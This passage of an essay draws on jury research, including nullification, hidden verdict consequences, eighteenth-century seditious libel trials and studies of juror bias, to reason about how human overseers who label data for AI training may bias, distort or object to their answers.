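The second experiment came from the American Revolution. Before 1776, about three-quarters of convictions at the Old Bailey led to transportation, usually seven years in the American colonies. The war stopped the ships, and people convicted of non-capital crimes went to prison instead, usually for less time. The conviction rate for those crimes rose by about five points. It fell again when transportation resumed, this time to Australia, but that change was not statistically significant. This evidence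 is weaker because nearly every offence had carried transportation, so there was no good comparison group to separate the effect of the penalty from other effects of the war.

Some jurors may have acquitted out of honest doubt. Suppose a juror considers a wrongful conviction c times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. She should convict only if the probability of guilt is above c/(1 + c). If the penalty is prison and c is 4, the threshold is 0.8. If the penalty is death and c is 19, the threshold is 0.95, and she should acquit a man who is 90% likely to be guilty, even if she judges the evidence correctly. But a higher threshold can't explain why a jury would find that 44 shillings were 39, so at least some juries knowingly gave false answers.

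The two kinds of adjustment should be treated differently. If an overseer reports a probability and the designer decides how much certainty the use requires, the overseer doesn't need to know what is at stake. Hiding the stakes then removes a reason to lie and has little downside. An overseer who is allowed to answer only yes or no has to choose a threshold, and can't choose it well without knowing how bad each error would be.

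### When jurors don't know

In American price-fixing cases, the judge triples whatever sum the jury awards, and since the 1970s courts have tended to keep this from jurors. Diamond and Casper, in *Blindfolding the Jury to Verdict Consequences* (1992), tested the practice on 1,022 people who had come to a courthouse in Illinois for jury service. They watched a 75-minute recorded trial in which a road builder sued two suppliers of crushed rock. An earlier trial had established that the suppliers fixed their prices, so the jurors only had to decide how much the builder had lost. His side claimed $490,000 and the suppliers said $35,000. Each juror chose a figure before any deliberation:

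| What the judge told the jurors | Average award |
|---|---|
| The award will be tripled | $155,281 |
| It will be tripled, but this should not affect your decision | $176,067 |
| The same, with the reason for tripling | $213,722 |
| Nothing about tripling | $211,960 |
| The judge will add money for punishment if necessary | $259,172 |
| Award whatever is reasonable and fair | $221,101 |

Jurors who knew only that the judge would triple the award gave 27% less than those who knew nothing about it. If they had simply divided by three, the average would have fallen to about $71,000. Telling jurors to ignore the tripling raised the average slightly, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

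The instruction did change what jurors talked about. Juries told about the tripling mentioned it 20.2 times on average while deliberating, compared with 4.5 times for juries also told to ignore it. Jurors can therefore discuss a fact less while it continues to influence them.

The explanation worked better. The judge said that Congress had chosen to triple damages to punish price-fixers and deter others, and that jurors who lowered their awards to offset the tripling would defeat that purpose. Jurors who heard this gave almost the same average award as jurors who didn't know about the tripling. Explanations don't always help, as Pickel's experiment on past convictions showed, but this one answered the jurors' worry that the builder would get more than he deserved.

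A vague hint had the worst result. Jurors who knew that the judge could add punishment to their awards gave the highest awards of all, although Diamond and Casper had expected them to leave punishment out. Mentioning punishment seems to have made the suppliers look more blameworthy. The jurors also couldn't tell how much the judge would add, so they may have tried to secure a large enough total themselves.

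The experiment can't show whether silence or an explanation gives more accurate awards. Diamond and Casper put the true loss at $210,000 to $215,000, but they took this range from the averages of the same two groups, so it isn't an independent check. The average awards were also further apart after deliberation, at $237,100 for juries that had heard the explanation and $250,750 for those that had heard nothing, though there were only ten juries in each group.

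Diamond and Casper preferred explaining the rule to jurors, because saying nothing doesn't work if one juror already knows that damages are tripled. In their survey of people eligible for jury service in Chicago, 2 out of 192 knew. At that rate, about 6% of six-person juries would include someone who knew, and that person could tell the others with no judge present to explain the rule. A juror who claims to know the rule may also be wrong. In one real case, a juror had heard from his daughter, a law student, that the court would quadruple the damages.

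### Insurance in the jury room

Few people know about tripling, but almost everyone knows that drivers have insurance. A jury that hears nothing about insurance will probably assume the defendant has it, and may award too much against someone who doesn't.

Recordings of real deliberations show how often jurors discuss insurance anyway. The Arizona Supreme Court let Diamond, Vidmar and colleagues film civil juries for *Juror Discussions During Civil Trials*, a study of the state's new rules for jurors. They recorded 50 juries, most of them in cases about car injuries, according to the ABA Journal's *A Peek into the Jury Room*. The American Bar Foundation reports that 95% of jurors agreed to take part. The litigants and their lawyers were less willing, so the cases were not a random sample.

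*Jury Room Ruminations on Forbidden Topics* (2001) found that jurors discussed insurance in more than four-fifths of the injury cases it covered, and lawyers' fees about as often. Jurors often wondered whether the plaintiff's own insurance had already paid the medical bills. That thought tends to lower an award, while thinking about the defendant's insurance tends to raise it. The researchers could seldom trace the size of an award to these conversations. This is only mildly reassuring, because the study had no comparison group of juries that never thought about insurance, and the price-fixing experiment shows that a fact can affect awards even when jurors rarely mention it.

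Mock juries behave similarly. Edith Greene and colleagues found that 96% of 90 mock juries discussed at least one forbidden topic, according to a summary on JD Supra.

### Jurors who think someone else will decide

Jurors who don't know the consequences of their answer might take less care over it. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Caldwell v. Mississippi* (1985) dealt with a related danger. Bobby Caldwell had shot and killed a grocery store owner during a robbery, and the jury had to choose between death and life in prison. His lawyers stressed that the jurors would decide whether he lived. The prosecutor answered that their decision would not be final, because the state's highest court would automatically review a death sentence.

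The review was real, but the remark gave a false impression of it. The U.S. Supreme Court decision quotes Mississippi law, under which the reviewing judges presumed that the jury was right and could overturn a death sentence only in extreme cases. The jury and the judges could therefore each leave the decision to the other, and a man might be executed without either having decided that he should be.

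The justices threw out the sentence. They feared that jurors who felt less responsible would choose less reliably and lean towards death. A jury might impose death just to express its disgust, trusting the higher court to correct a mistake. Since that court would review a death sentence but not a life sentence, jurors who wanted someone else to decide would have to vote for death. Jurors who favoured death could also use the promise of review to win over hesitant ones. The justices were predicting how jurors would reason and had no experiment that measured the effect.

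The juries in *Shannon* and *Caldwell* had different jobs. Shannon's jury only had to decide whether he was guilty, so the punishment was irrelevant to its question. Caldwell's jury had to choose the punishment, and it could hardly do that well while believing that the choice was someone else's. Yet both rulings depend on how people behave when they think about the consequences of their answer. Jurors who know the consequences may bend the facts, as Hobbs's jury did, but they may not examine the facts closely if they think their answer has no consequences.

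A court can avoid some of this conflict by hiding the particular result while still letting jurors know that their answer matters. Jurors in a burglary trial don't know the sentence, but they can see the defendant and know that they may send him to prison. Someone estimating a tram line's maintenance costs has no such reminder. A designer could tell her that people will rely on her figure and that an error in either direction would do harm, without saying which transit plan the figure supports.

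It is harder to make an overseer feel responsible if her answer is one of thousands. A designer can't honestly tell her that everything depends on it, and she may be less careful if she knows other overseers will check her work. Suppose three people answer each question independently and the majority decides. If each is right 90% of the time, the majority is right 97% of the time. But if each relies on the other two to catch mistakes and is right only 75% of the time, the majority is right only 84% of the time, worse than one careful person working alone. These figures are invented, but a designer could measure the real ones by telling only some overseers about the checks, then comparing the two groups' accuracy on questions with known answers.

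Using many overseers who work separately limits the harm when a few of them find out what their answers are for. If 1% find out, about 100 out of 10,000 answers come from people who know. On a jury, one person who knows the consequences can influence everyone else, whereas an overseer working separately can distort only their own answers.

Having many questions to answer doesn't stop people from caring about the consequences, either. Old Bailey jurors sat for one to three weeks, hearing many cases, and in the early 1800s a trial may have lasted only about eight minutes. They still changed their verdicts to save people from being hanged. An explanation like the one about tripling might not have stopped them, because it works only on people who accept the reason it gives, and many of these jurors seem to have thought death too harsh a penalty for theft.

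## Jurors who follow their own sense of justice

The Old Bailey jurors who undervalued stolen goods to save a thief from hanging practised a form of jury nullification. A jury nullifies when it believes the prosecution has proved everything the crime requires and understands that the law calls for a conviction, but acquits because it thinks a conviction would be unjust. A jury that convicts only of a lesser offence for the same reason nullifies in part.

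From outside the jury room, nullification looks like any other acquittal. The British judge David Neuberger (2012), in *Lord Erskine and Trial by Jury*, tells of a man whose garden wall blocked drivers' view of the road and had caused several serious accidents. He offered to rebuild it at his own expense, but the council refused permission. After his son died in an accident there, he moved the wall anyway, and the council prosecuted him. A jury might acquit such a man for any of these reasons:

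| | Do the jurors think he moved the wall? | Do they think the law forbade it? |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding | Yes | No, they wrongly think an owner may always remove a danger |
| Honest doubt | They aren't sure, because someone else might have done it | Yes |
| Leniency in a close case | Very probably, but sympathy tips them towards doubt | Yes |
| Nullification | Yes | Yes |

In a close case, even the jurors may not know whether they are nullifying, because sympathy for a defendant can make the evidence against him seem weaker.

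### Why courts can't prevent it

Jurors deliberate in private and give no reasons for a general verdict. In American courts the prosecution can't appeal an acquittal, and nobody can punish the jurors for it.

English judges used to punish jurors who followed their own sense of justice. In 1665 Chief Justice Kelyng fined jurors who had acquitted three Quakers of holding an illegal religious meeting, because he feared that a "headstrong jury" could overthrow the course of justice. Five years later another jury acquitted the Quakers William Penn and William Mead against the court's instructions. The court fined the jurors and imprisoned one of them, Edward Bushell, for not paying. Chief Justice Vaughan freed him in *Bushell's Case* (1670), which ended these punishments.

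Justice Horace Gray, in his dissent in *Sparf & Hansen v. U S* (1895), explains Vaughan's reasoning. A judge's direction on the law is always conditional, telling jurors to decide for one side if they find certain facts. A general verdict doesn't reveal which facts the jurors found, so the judge can't show that they disobeyed. Vaughan also argued that a juror swears to what he concludes from the evidence by his own understanding, and that juries would be useless if they had to follow the judge on the law. The first argument works only for general verdicts, because a jury that has to give a written answer on each fact reveals which facts it found.

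In the case that prompted Gray's dissent, two sailors, Herman Sparf and Hans Hansen, stood trial for murdering their ship's second mate. A juror asked whether the jury could convict them of manslaughter instead. The judge replied that the jury had "the physical power to do so", but that nothing in the case justified a manslaughter verdict and jurors should follow the court's instructions on the law. The jury convicted both men of murder, and the court sentenced them to death.

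A majority of the U.S. Supreme Court approved the judge's instructions, although it ordered a new trial for Sparf because the jury had wrongly heard one of Hansen's confessions as evidence against Sparf. The majority reasoned that if juries could decide the law, one jury might declare a statute valid and the next might declare it void. But it also held that a judge may never order a jury to convict. American jurors therefore have the power to ignore the law, even though they have a duty to follow it. Gray thought they also had the right to decide the law.

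Most American judges don't tell jurors about this power. In 1969 a federal appeals court upheld a judge's refusal to let the defence argue for nullification at the trial of protesters who had burned military draft files. The judge in Neuberger's story, however, told the jurors that the man had no defence, and that nobody could appeal against a verdict of not guilty.

### The seditious libel trials

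In eighteenth-century England, juries in seditious libel trials openly resisted being limited to a narrow question. Seditious libel meant publishing something that stirred up contempt for the government, and truth was no defence.

At first, juries could consider the whole charge. In 1688 seven bishops stood trial for a petition asking James II not to make them distribute and read a royal declaration in their churches. The four judges split evenly on whether the petition was a libel and left the question to the jury, which acquitted the bishops.

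Around 1730 Chief Justice Raymond began telling juries that judges would decide whether the words were seditious. Jurors decided only whether the defendant had published the words and whether the words referred to what the prosecution said they did. If a newspaper attacked "the K—", for example, the jurors decided whether that meant the king. Since it was usually obvious who had published a paper and whom it was about, a jury that kept to these two questions could rarely acquit.

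Some juries acquitted anyway. In 1752 Chief Justice Lee told the jurors trying William Owen that the prosecution had proved publication and they could not avoid finding him guilty. They found him not guilty and held to that verdict. Because the judge had defined the question as whether Owen published the paper, the verdict meant that he had not, although he plainly had.

Another jury resisted without giving a false answer. In December 1769 Henry Woodfall's newspaper, the *Public Advertiser*, printed a letter by an anonymous writer, "Junius", attacking George III. Woodfall and another printer, John Miller, stood trial in 1770 before Lord Mansfield, the Chief Justice, who gave the usual narrow directions. Miller's jury acquitted him, while Woodfall's found him "guilty of printing and publishing only". Woodfall's jurors had answered truthfully about publication, and the word "only" signalled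 that they would go no further. But the verdict left unclear what they had decided about the letter's meaning, so the court ordered a new trial.

The verdict caused a dispute in Parliament. Lord Camden, a former judge who had told his own juries that they could decide the law, declared that Mansfield's doctrine was not the law of England and put written questions to him. Mansfield avoided answering them and refused to set a date for a debate.

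The best-known trial involved William Shipley, the Dean of St Asaph in Wales. His brother-in-law, the lawyer William Jones, had written a dialogue between a scholar and a farmer to explain why Parliament needed reform, and Shipley had it printed. The Treasury refused to pay for a prosecution, so it went ahead privately. vLex's *The whole Proceedings on an Indictment in the Case of the KING* opens in 1783, when the court postponed the trial at the prosecution's request because a man from London had been giving prospective jurors pamphlets about the powers of juries.

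At the trial in August 1784, Justice Buller told the jurors to decide only whether Shipley had published the dialogue and whether it meant what the prosecution said. He declined to say whether it was a libel. The jurors found Shipley "guilty of publishing only", much as Woodfall's jury had. After a long argument, Buller persuaded them to change this to "Guilty of publishing, but whether a libel or not the jury do not find". Shipley was thus convicted of publishing a paper that neither the judge nor the jury had found criminal.

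His lawyer, Thomas Erskine, asked for a new trial, arguing that the jury had a right to decide the whole charge. The prosecution's lawyer, Edward Bearcroft, agreed that juries had this right. Mansfield suggested that he call it a power, but Bearcroft insisted on "right". Mansfield still refused a new trial, partly because he feared that nobody would know what the law allowed if each jury could define libel for itself. This objection misses much of Erskine's argument, because Erskine accepted that the judge should explain what a libel was. He wanted the jurors to apply that explanation to the pamphlet, as they would apply the definition of murder to a killing.

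The judges eventually released Shipley because the pamphlet, as the indictment presented it, was not libellous. *Crosby on the Dean of St. Asaph's Case* (2018) summarises the account of the legal scholar Kevin Crosby, who describes a guilty verdict under this system as a special verdict in practice. The jury said "guilty", but it had answered only questions of fact, and the judges still had to decide whether there had been a crime.

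Parliament ended the system with Fox's Libel Act of 1792, which largely adopted Erskine's position. The Act allowed juries to give a general verdict on the whole charge, and stopped judges from requiring a conviction merely because the defendant had published the words and they meant what the prosecution claimed. Judges could still give their opinion on the law.

Juries asked the wider question were not always more lenient. Later that year Erskine defended Thomas Paine, whose *Rights of Man* had attacked the established order. The jury convicted Paine without waiting for the prosecutor to finish his reply or the judge to sum up. Neuberger suspects that the authorities had packed the jury.

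The libel judges had split the charge into questions that jurors could answer accurately, but they left out the question of what made publishing a crime. A list of sub-questions can fail in the same way even when each question is clear and every answer is correct.

### *United States v. Spock*

American judges have long been wary of asking criminal juries separate questions, an attitude Judge Gregg Costa traces to English law that predates the United States. When the civil rules on special verdicts came up for amendment in 1963, Justices Hugo Black and William Douglas opposed such verdicts even in civil cases, citing the seditious libel trials.

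The U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit's *United States v. Benjamin Spock* (1969) gives the fullest argument against them. The government charged Spock, a famous paediatrician, and several other campaigners against the Vietnam War with conspiring to help young men resist the draft. The trial judge asked the jury for a general verdict and for yes-or-no answers to ten questions. The first three were about whether the defendants had conspired to counsel, to aid or to abet men in refusing military service. Six more were the same questions about two documents that registered men had to carry, and the last was about hindering the draft in general. The jury convicted four defendants and answered most of the questions against them.

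The appeals court threw out the convictions. It feared that a juror who wanted to acquit might feel obliged to answer each question against the defendant, and so reach a conviction he would have resisted if he had considered the case as a whole. The judge had not asked about anything improper, but he had steered the jury by choosing the questions. The court considered the objection that if the law is consistent and the questions are sound, a juror who follows them to a conviction has done what he should. It accepted this reasoning for civil cases, but held that jurors in criminal cases speak for the community's conscience and so may consider "more than logic".

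The government pointed out that the jurors were supposed to answer the questions only after agreeing on guilt. The court doubted that they would follow this order, especially as the judge had said that the questions would help them understand the issues. It suggested that a judge who wanted to know the basis of a verdict could have the jury answer questions after returning it. The court then ordered acquittals for Spock and one other defendant, because the evidence against them was too weak, and new trials for the other two.

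Written questions led to more acquittals in one of Sood's experiments, which counts against the court's prediction. But her mock jurors were judging ordinary crimes, and the court was most concerned about political trials.

A juror who accepts each element of a charge but resists convicting may also have an ordinary doubt about guilt, because small doubts about each element add up (the conjunction problem). If she is 95% sure of each of four independent elements, she is only 81% sure of all four, and should acquit if she needs to be 90% sure. Asking her for one verdict on the whole charge lets her act on this doubt as well as on her conscience.

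The decision never became a constitutional ban. In a later case from Maine, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit (1975) held that special questions had not made a trial fundamentally unfair, although Maine's rules did not allow them. Federal courts have also accepted such questions when the sentence depends on a particular fact and in treason cases, where the Constitution requires proof of a specific act.

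### Abuse by jurors and abuse by the state

Jurors who can ignore a cruel law can also ignore a law that protects people they despise, which worries people who want to confine jurors to narrow questions. In 1955 an all-white jury in Mississippi took little more than an hour to acquit two white men of murdering Emmett Till, a Black fourteen-year-old. The men later told a magazine how they had killed him.

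Defenders of the jury's freedom worry more about the state. Erskine argued that tyranny is impossible while ordinary people control criminal justice, because "the people will not execute tyrannical law against themselves". Neuberger agrees that a jury may refuse to convict if it thinks a law is unjust or a prosecution should never have been brought. On this view, giving jurors a list of narrow questions lets the authorities use the jury's reputation for fairness while keeping the important decision for themselves.

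Whether jurors should follow their own sense of justice depends largely on which is more likely to be unjust, the law or their objection to it, and on how quickly someone else can correct a bad law. Parliament took 22 years to respond to the problem that Woodfall's jury had raised, and until then a printer's best hope was often a stubborn jury.

Narrow questions also put much more pressure on a juror who is unwilling to give a false answer than on one who has already decided to protect a killer and can answer "no" to the first question. So the method may suppress honest objections to an unjust law more effectively than it suppresses prejudice.

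### How common nullification is

Nobody can count nullified verdicts directly, because juries don't give reasons. Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel tried to estimate how common they are in *The American Jury* (1966). They asked judges in 3,576 criminal trials how they would have decided the case without a jury, and used the judges' comments to explain disagreements between judge and jury. They attributed 34% of the disagreements to the evidence alone, 21% to the jurors' values alone (their feelings about the law or the defendant), and 45% to a mixture of the two.

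Judge and jury disagreed in roughly a fifth to a quarter of the trials, so values alone account for a disagreement in about one trial in twenty. This is only a rough guide to nullification, because the explanations came from judges, who had not heard the deliberations, and some jurors may have thought that the law agreed with their values. The large mixed category led Kalven and Zeisel to suggest that uncertain evidence frees jurors to follow their sympathies, and that jurors rarely defy the law outright.

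Jurors were more lenient than judges partly because they disliked some laws, such as those on gambling and hunting, and thought some offences too trivial to punish. They also sympathised with defendants who had already suffered enough, who faced too harsh a penalty, or whose victims were partly to blame.

Irwin Horowitz, who also ran the experiment on split trials, tested what happens when jurors learn of their power. In 1985 he assigned 45 six-person mock juries to one of three cases: a murder during a robbery, a death caused by a drunk driver, and a mercy killing. Some juries received standard instructions, and others received a mild statement of their power based on one used in Maryland. The rest were told explicitly that they had the final authority to decide whether to apply the law and could acquit if applying it would be unjust.

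The explicit instruction made juries more lenient towards the defendant in the mercy killing and harsher towards the drunk driver, but made no clear difference in the murder case. Juries given this instruction also spent less time on the evidence and more on the defendant's character and their own experiences. Each combination of case and instruction had only five juries, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. A larger experiment in 1988, with 144 juries, found the same pattern of leniency towards sympathetic defendants and harshness towards dangerous ones. The information had this effect whether the judge or the defence lawyer gave it, but the effect was smaller when the prosecutor challenged the information.

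The harsher verdicts are a problem for supporters of nullification instructions, because nullification is supposed to work only in the defendant's favour. Nothing in the instruction lowered the standard of proof, but jurors seem to have understood it as general permission to follow their feelings. In a 2006 experiment, Horowitz, Norbert Kerr and colleagues varied how likeable the victim was. The victim's likeability affected verdicts only when jurors had heard about nullification and the case was a mercy killing, which raised doubts about the fairness of the law. It had no effect when jurors heard the same instruction in a case of murder for profit.

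### An overseer who never objects

The third premise of the argument from precedent requires overseers to answer the question as given. An overseer who always does so cannot object to the purpose of the answers.

Suppose an overseer has to say whether a nickname in a short message refers to a certain politician. This looks like a harmless question about language, and it is almost the same one that Mansfield gave to Woodfall's jury. The answers might help a news archive organise its articles, or they might train a system to find a government's critics. Woodfall's jurors could read the whole letter and knew that a man might go to prison, but the overseer sees only one message and doesn't know how her answer will be used. This missing context makes it hard for her to bias the answer, but it also stops her from refusing to help with something she would find abhorrent.

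Even overseers who knew the purpose would have less influence than jurors. Suppose 5% of people would refuse to help punish a critic. A randomly chosen jury of twelve has a 46% chance of including at least one of them, and one is enough to prevent a conviction where verdicts must be unanimous. If a developer puts a different question to each of 10,000 people, about 500 refuse, and the developer can send their questions to someone else. If the developer leaves the refusals out of the training data, a model that imitates the overseers will not learn to refuse.

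A designer who wants to keep this check must also protect overseers from manipulation. Christiano counted a clever argument for sabotaging the project as an attack on the overseer. But if the project is harmful, a good argument against it could also persuade an overseer to sabotage it. Making overseers immune to such arguments protects good projects from manipulation, but it also prevents overseers from being persuaded to resist harmful ones. Leaving them open to persuasion gives attackers a way to manipulate them, and Horowitz's results suggest that people who feel free to follow their consciences may also follow their prejudices.

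If an overseer objects by giving a false answer, as Owen's jury did, the designer may mistake it for an error or never notice it, and a model may learn from it. If she answers truthfully and adds an objection, as Woodfall's jury did, the data remain accurate and the designer can see that something is wrong. She could also openly refuse to answer. A scheme could allow both added objections and open refusals without letting any single overseer decide the outcome.

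Someone would still have to act on the objections. The libel judges had kept the most important question for themselves until an Act of Parliament returned it to juries. A developer who sets the task and also reviews every complaint about it has similar control. An independent reviewer would need to see enough of the task to judge whether an objection was justified, but low-bandwidth oversight is designed to keep any one overseer from seeing that much.

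## Bias that remains when evidence is restricted

A juror who nullifies knowingly sets the law aside, but jurors can also treat defendants unequally without meaning to. Bias is a systematic effect of something that should make no difference, such as a defendant's race in a burglary trial. Random error also makes answers wrong, but in no consistent direction. Suppose two equally large groups of defendants face equally strong evidence. If juries convict 70% of each group, some verdicts may be mistakes, but the mistakes don't depend on the group. If juries convict 60% of one group and 80% of the other, the juries are biased, even though the overall rate is still 70%.

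Collecting more answers reduces the effect of random errors, which tend to cancel out, but it doesn't remove a bias that most people share. A model trained to imitate those people will learn that bias.

### What courts can't exclude

Exclusion rules can remove bias that comes from evidence, such as a past conviction. But jurors still see the defendant's age, skin colour and clothes, and they hear his name. They also arrive with opinions about the police, drugs or immigration.

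A judge can exclude a confession from a trial, but jurors may have already read about it in a newspaper months before. In a 1999 meta-analysis, Steblay and colleagues combined 44 tests of the effect of pretrial publicity, with 5,755 participants. People who had seen negative coverage of a defendant were more likely to think him guilty, with a correlation of 0.16. If half of all participants voted guilty, that would mean about 58% of those who saw the coverage and 42% of those who didn't. The effect was larger when more time passed between the coverage and the verdict, which suggests that postponing a trial to let publicity fade may not reduce the bias.

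AI designers can remove more biasing information than courts can. They can delete names and photographs from a document before an overseer reads it, and an overseer estimating a tram line's maintenance costs has no defendant to look at. But if she dislikes trams, her estimate may still be biased.

### Race and the jury pool

Bias is hard to measure by comparing seated juries, because American lawyers help to choose them. A skilled defence lawyer may get both a more sympathetic jury and a better result for other reasons. Economists therefore study the jury pool, the group of potential jurors whom the court sends to a trial, because its make-up varies by chance from day to day.

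*The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials* (Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson, 2010) applied this method to felony trials in two Florida counties. Juries convicted Black defendants 16 percentage points more often than white defendants when the jury pool had no Black members, but the gap disappeared when the pool had at least one.

The 16-point gap alone would not prove bias, since the cases against Black and white defendants may differ in strength. But cases were matched with jury pools by chance, so the strength of the evidence is a poor explanation for why the gap depended on the pool. The comparison doesn't show what Black jurors did in the jury room, because a Black member of the pool might not have been seated on the jury. Their presence in the pool could still have affected the verdict, for instance if a prosecutor used a strike on them and then had to accept someone they would otherwise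 have struck.

Thomas's *Are Juries Fair?*, a study of juries in England and Wales, is more reassuring. She showed all-white juries at Winchester and Nottingham the same assault case with a white, Black or Asian defendant, and found that they did not discriminate against the minority defendants. She also examined more than 68,000 real verdicts and found a conviction rate of 63% for white and Asian defendants and 67% for Black defendants.

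Mock-jury experiments suggest a small average racial bias. Mitchell and colleagues' 2005 meta-analysis of 34 studies, with 7,397 participants, found that people were more likely to convict a defendant of another race than one of their own. The effect was 0.09 standard deviations, roughly the difference between conviction rates of 50% and 54%.

These findings can all be correct. Thomas's figures for real verdicts are averages over every jury, which can hide biases in opposite directions. If half of all juries convicted minority defendants 10 percentage points too often and the other half 10 points too seldom, the overall rate would look fair, yet a defendant's chance of conviction would vary by 20 points depending on the jury. The Florida method can detect this kind of variation. Thomas's simulated case avoids the problem by keeping the evidence the same, but it was only one case, and the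 jurors knew that nobody would go to prison.

The courts also differ. Most Florida juries have six members, so each juror has more influence than on an English jury of twelve, and Florida lawyers can strike potential jurors without giving a reason.

### The politics of Swedish lay judges

Serious criminal cases in Sweden go to a professional judge and three lay judges, each with one vote. Political parties nominate the lay judges for four-year terms. *Politics in the Courtroom* (Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson, 2019) uses the Gothenburg court's more or less random assignment of lay judges to cases. The lay judges receive their dates far in advance and don't learn which case they will hear until they arrive.

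Anwar and colleagues examined 956 cases from 2009 to 2012, mostly involving violence or threats, and left out defendants who fully admitted guilt. Having a member of the Sweden Democrats, a far-right party opposed to immigration, on the panel made no difference to convictions on average, but it raised the share of charges that ended in conviction by 17 percentage points for defendants with Arabic names. A member of the Left Party, which campaigns as a feminist party, raised the share by 14 points in cases with a female victim. General severity does not explain the Left Party result, since the party's voters are less likely than most Swedes to want harsher sentences.

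The estimate for Arabic names rests on little data. Only 101 defendants in the sample had a Sweden Democrat on their panel. If Arabic names were as common among them as among all defendants (22%), about 20 people fell into the group that produced the 17-point result.

Anwar and colleagues also point out that the study can't show which panels were closer to the truth. A Left Party member might be biased against men accused of attacking women, or might correct colleagues who take such attacks too lightly. Either way, defendants in comparable cases had different chances of conviction for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

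### Gender and shared background

*The Effect of Own-Gender Jurors on Conviction Rates* (Hoekstra and Street, 2021) uses another source of chance, the random order in which Florida potential jurors are numbered. The jury usually consists of the first six people whom nobody removes. In a pool of 30, the first person has a 38% chance of serving and the last has a 2% chance. Hoekstra and Street used these chances and the order of men and women in each pool to calculate the expected number of women on each jury, which doesn't depend on what the lawyers later did.

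In 1,481 cases, having more women on the jury did not change conviction rates overall. But on drug charges, one extra juror of the defendant's own gender lowered the conviction rate by 30 percentage points, with no clear effect for driving, property or violent offences. The drug result remained statistically significant after a correction for testing several types of crime, but it came mainly from female defendants, who made up only 16% of the sample. It is also unclear why gender would matter so much for drug charges and not for violent ones, so the result needs to be replicated elsewhere.

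Historical evidence shows a similar contrast between the average and particular types of case. Women first served on juries at the Old Bailey in 1921. *A Jury of Her Peers* (Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson, 2017) compared more than 3,000 London cases from before and after the change and found little effect on the overall conviction rate. But as Hoekstra and Street summarise the results, convictions rose for sex offences, and convictions for violent crimes against women rose relative to those for violent crimes against men.

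In Stockholm, the bias appeared in sentences but not in verdicts. Ahrsjö, Niknami and Palme (2024), in *Identity in Court Decision-Making*, studied lay judges who shared a defendant's gender, ethnic background, education or income level. Each additional lay judge from the same group made a prison sentence 4% to 6% less likely, or about one percentage point, since 22% of defendants went to prison. As a check, Ahrsjö and colleagues tested similarities that shouldn't matter, such as being born in the same month, and found no effect.

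Shared background did not change the verdicts in Stockholm, but 94% of them were guilty, which left little room for it to do so. The panels had more discretion over the punishment. An overseer who rates answers on a scale has similar discretion on every question, so a test that counts only clear mistakes could miss bias in her ratings.

### Questioning and removing jurors

If bias comes from the person and not the evidence, a court can try to choose different people. Questioning potential jurors works best on those who recognise their bias and admit it. Lawyers have to guess which of the others are biased, and wealthy clients sometimes pay jury consultants to help.

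Murthy, Krishnamaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning*, tested how well such guesses work. Online participants filled in a questionnaire, read about an employee who claimed that he or she had been wrongly dismissed, and chose a side. Three consultants saw only the questionnaires and the case materials, and predicted each person's choice. The researchers also trained a random forest, a program that combines many simple decision trees, on 273 participants. They then compared its predictions with the consultants' majority view for another 137 people, of whom 78 had sided with the employee and 59 with the employer. The counts below follow from the accuracy figures that Murthy and colleagues report:

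| Prediction method | Correct overall | Employer's supporters identified | Employee's supporters wrongly labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess "employee" | 57% | 0 of 59 | 0 of 78 |
| Consultants | 69% | 36 of 59 | 19 of 78 |
| Random forest | 82% | 45 of 59 | 11 of 78 |

The consultants did only moderately better than someone who gave the same answer every time. If the employee's lawyer could have removed everyone the program labelled as favouring the employer, 14 of the employer's 59 supporters would have remained.

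Adding race and gender did not improve the program's accuracy once its data included people's attitudes. This suggests that lawyers who remove jurors because of race or gender, which American law forbids, are also relying on a poor guide to jurors' opinions. But the questionnaire asked about discrimination and fairness at work, which were close to the subject of the case. A designer could ask transit overseers what they think of trams, but would struggle to write a useful questionnaire for people who answer thousands of unrelated sub-questions. The experiment also covered only one civil case and did not include deliberation.

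Even if lawyers could accurately predict which way jurors lean, the jury wouldn't necessarily be fair, because each lawyer wants jurors who favour their own side. If one side can afford better predictions, its strikes may make the jury more biased.

Removing jurors also comes too late to correct an unrepresentative pool. *Unequal Jury Representation and Its Consequences* (Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson, 2021) compared the home areas of about 300,000 potential jurors in Harris County, Texas, with the county's population. Some areas supplied as little as 30% of the jurors expected from their population, and many supplied more than 200%. The over-represented areas were richer and whiter. Most of the imbalance existed before the lawyers questioned anyone.

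Texas juries can set sentences as well as decide guilt. In 734 trials where a life sentence was possible, Black defendants received harsher sentences when chance put more people from areas over-represented in jury pools into the pool for their trial. Anwar and colleagues estimated that pools matching the county's population would cut the median sentence for Black defendants from 31.5 years to 16, counting an acquittal as zero. They treat this estimate as an upper limit, partly because their population figures came from 2000 and some areas had since grown quickly. The records did not include jurors' race, so the cause could be race, income or something else about the neighbourhoods.

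The simplest remedy is for courts to send more summonses to areas that supply too few jurors. A few American courts already do this at fairly low cost. The equivalent for an AI developer is to check who signs up as an overseer before putting much effort into screening.

### Mixed panels and deliberation

A random draw often produces a panel with nobody from a small group. If 4% of eligible people belong to a minority, 36% of 25-person pools and 78% of six-person juries will have no minority members. The Florida results suggest that their absence can matter a great deal. A court could reserve places for minority jurors, but it would then be choosing people by race, which American courts try to prevent lawyers from doing.

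Mixing people with different views also doesn't guarantee that their biases will cancel out. Anwar and colleagues found that in Gothenburg cases with a female victim, sitting with a Left Party member raised the share of charges on which a lay judge voted to convict by 13 percentage points. Fewer than 2% of lay judges formally dissented from a verdict, so some may have gone along with the majority to avoid a dispute. But Anwar and colleagues estimated that at least 16% of the influence in these cases came from something other than a wish for unanimity.

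Left Party members sometimes moved other lay judges away from the members' own apparent views. Lay judges who sat with one were more likely to convict defendants with Arabic names, although the party opposes racism. Anwar and colleagues suspect that the disagreement made the others on the panel hold more firmly to their own positions.

Deliberation can expose a prejudiced argument to jurors who don't share the prejudice, but it offers less protection when most of the jury shares it. Earlier research that Anwar and colleagues cite found that a jury's verdict usually follows the view of an initial two-thirds majority, and that discussion can make members' views more extreme.

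Combining votes can magnify a shared bias even without discussion. Suppose the evidence is so evenly balanced that each of eleven people has a 50% chance of voting to convict, and a shared prejudice raises this to 60%. If they vote independently and the majority decides, the chance of a conviction rises from 50% to 75%. Majority voting among overseers has the same weakness, and adding more overseers makes it worse.

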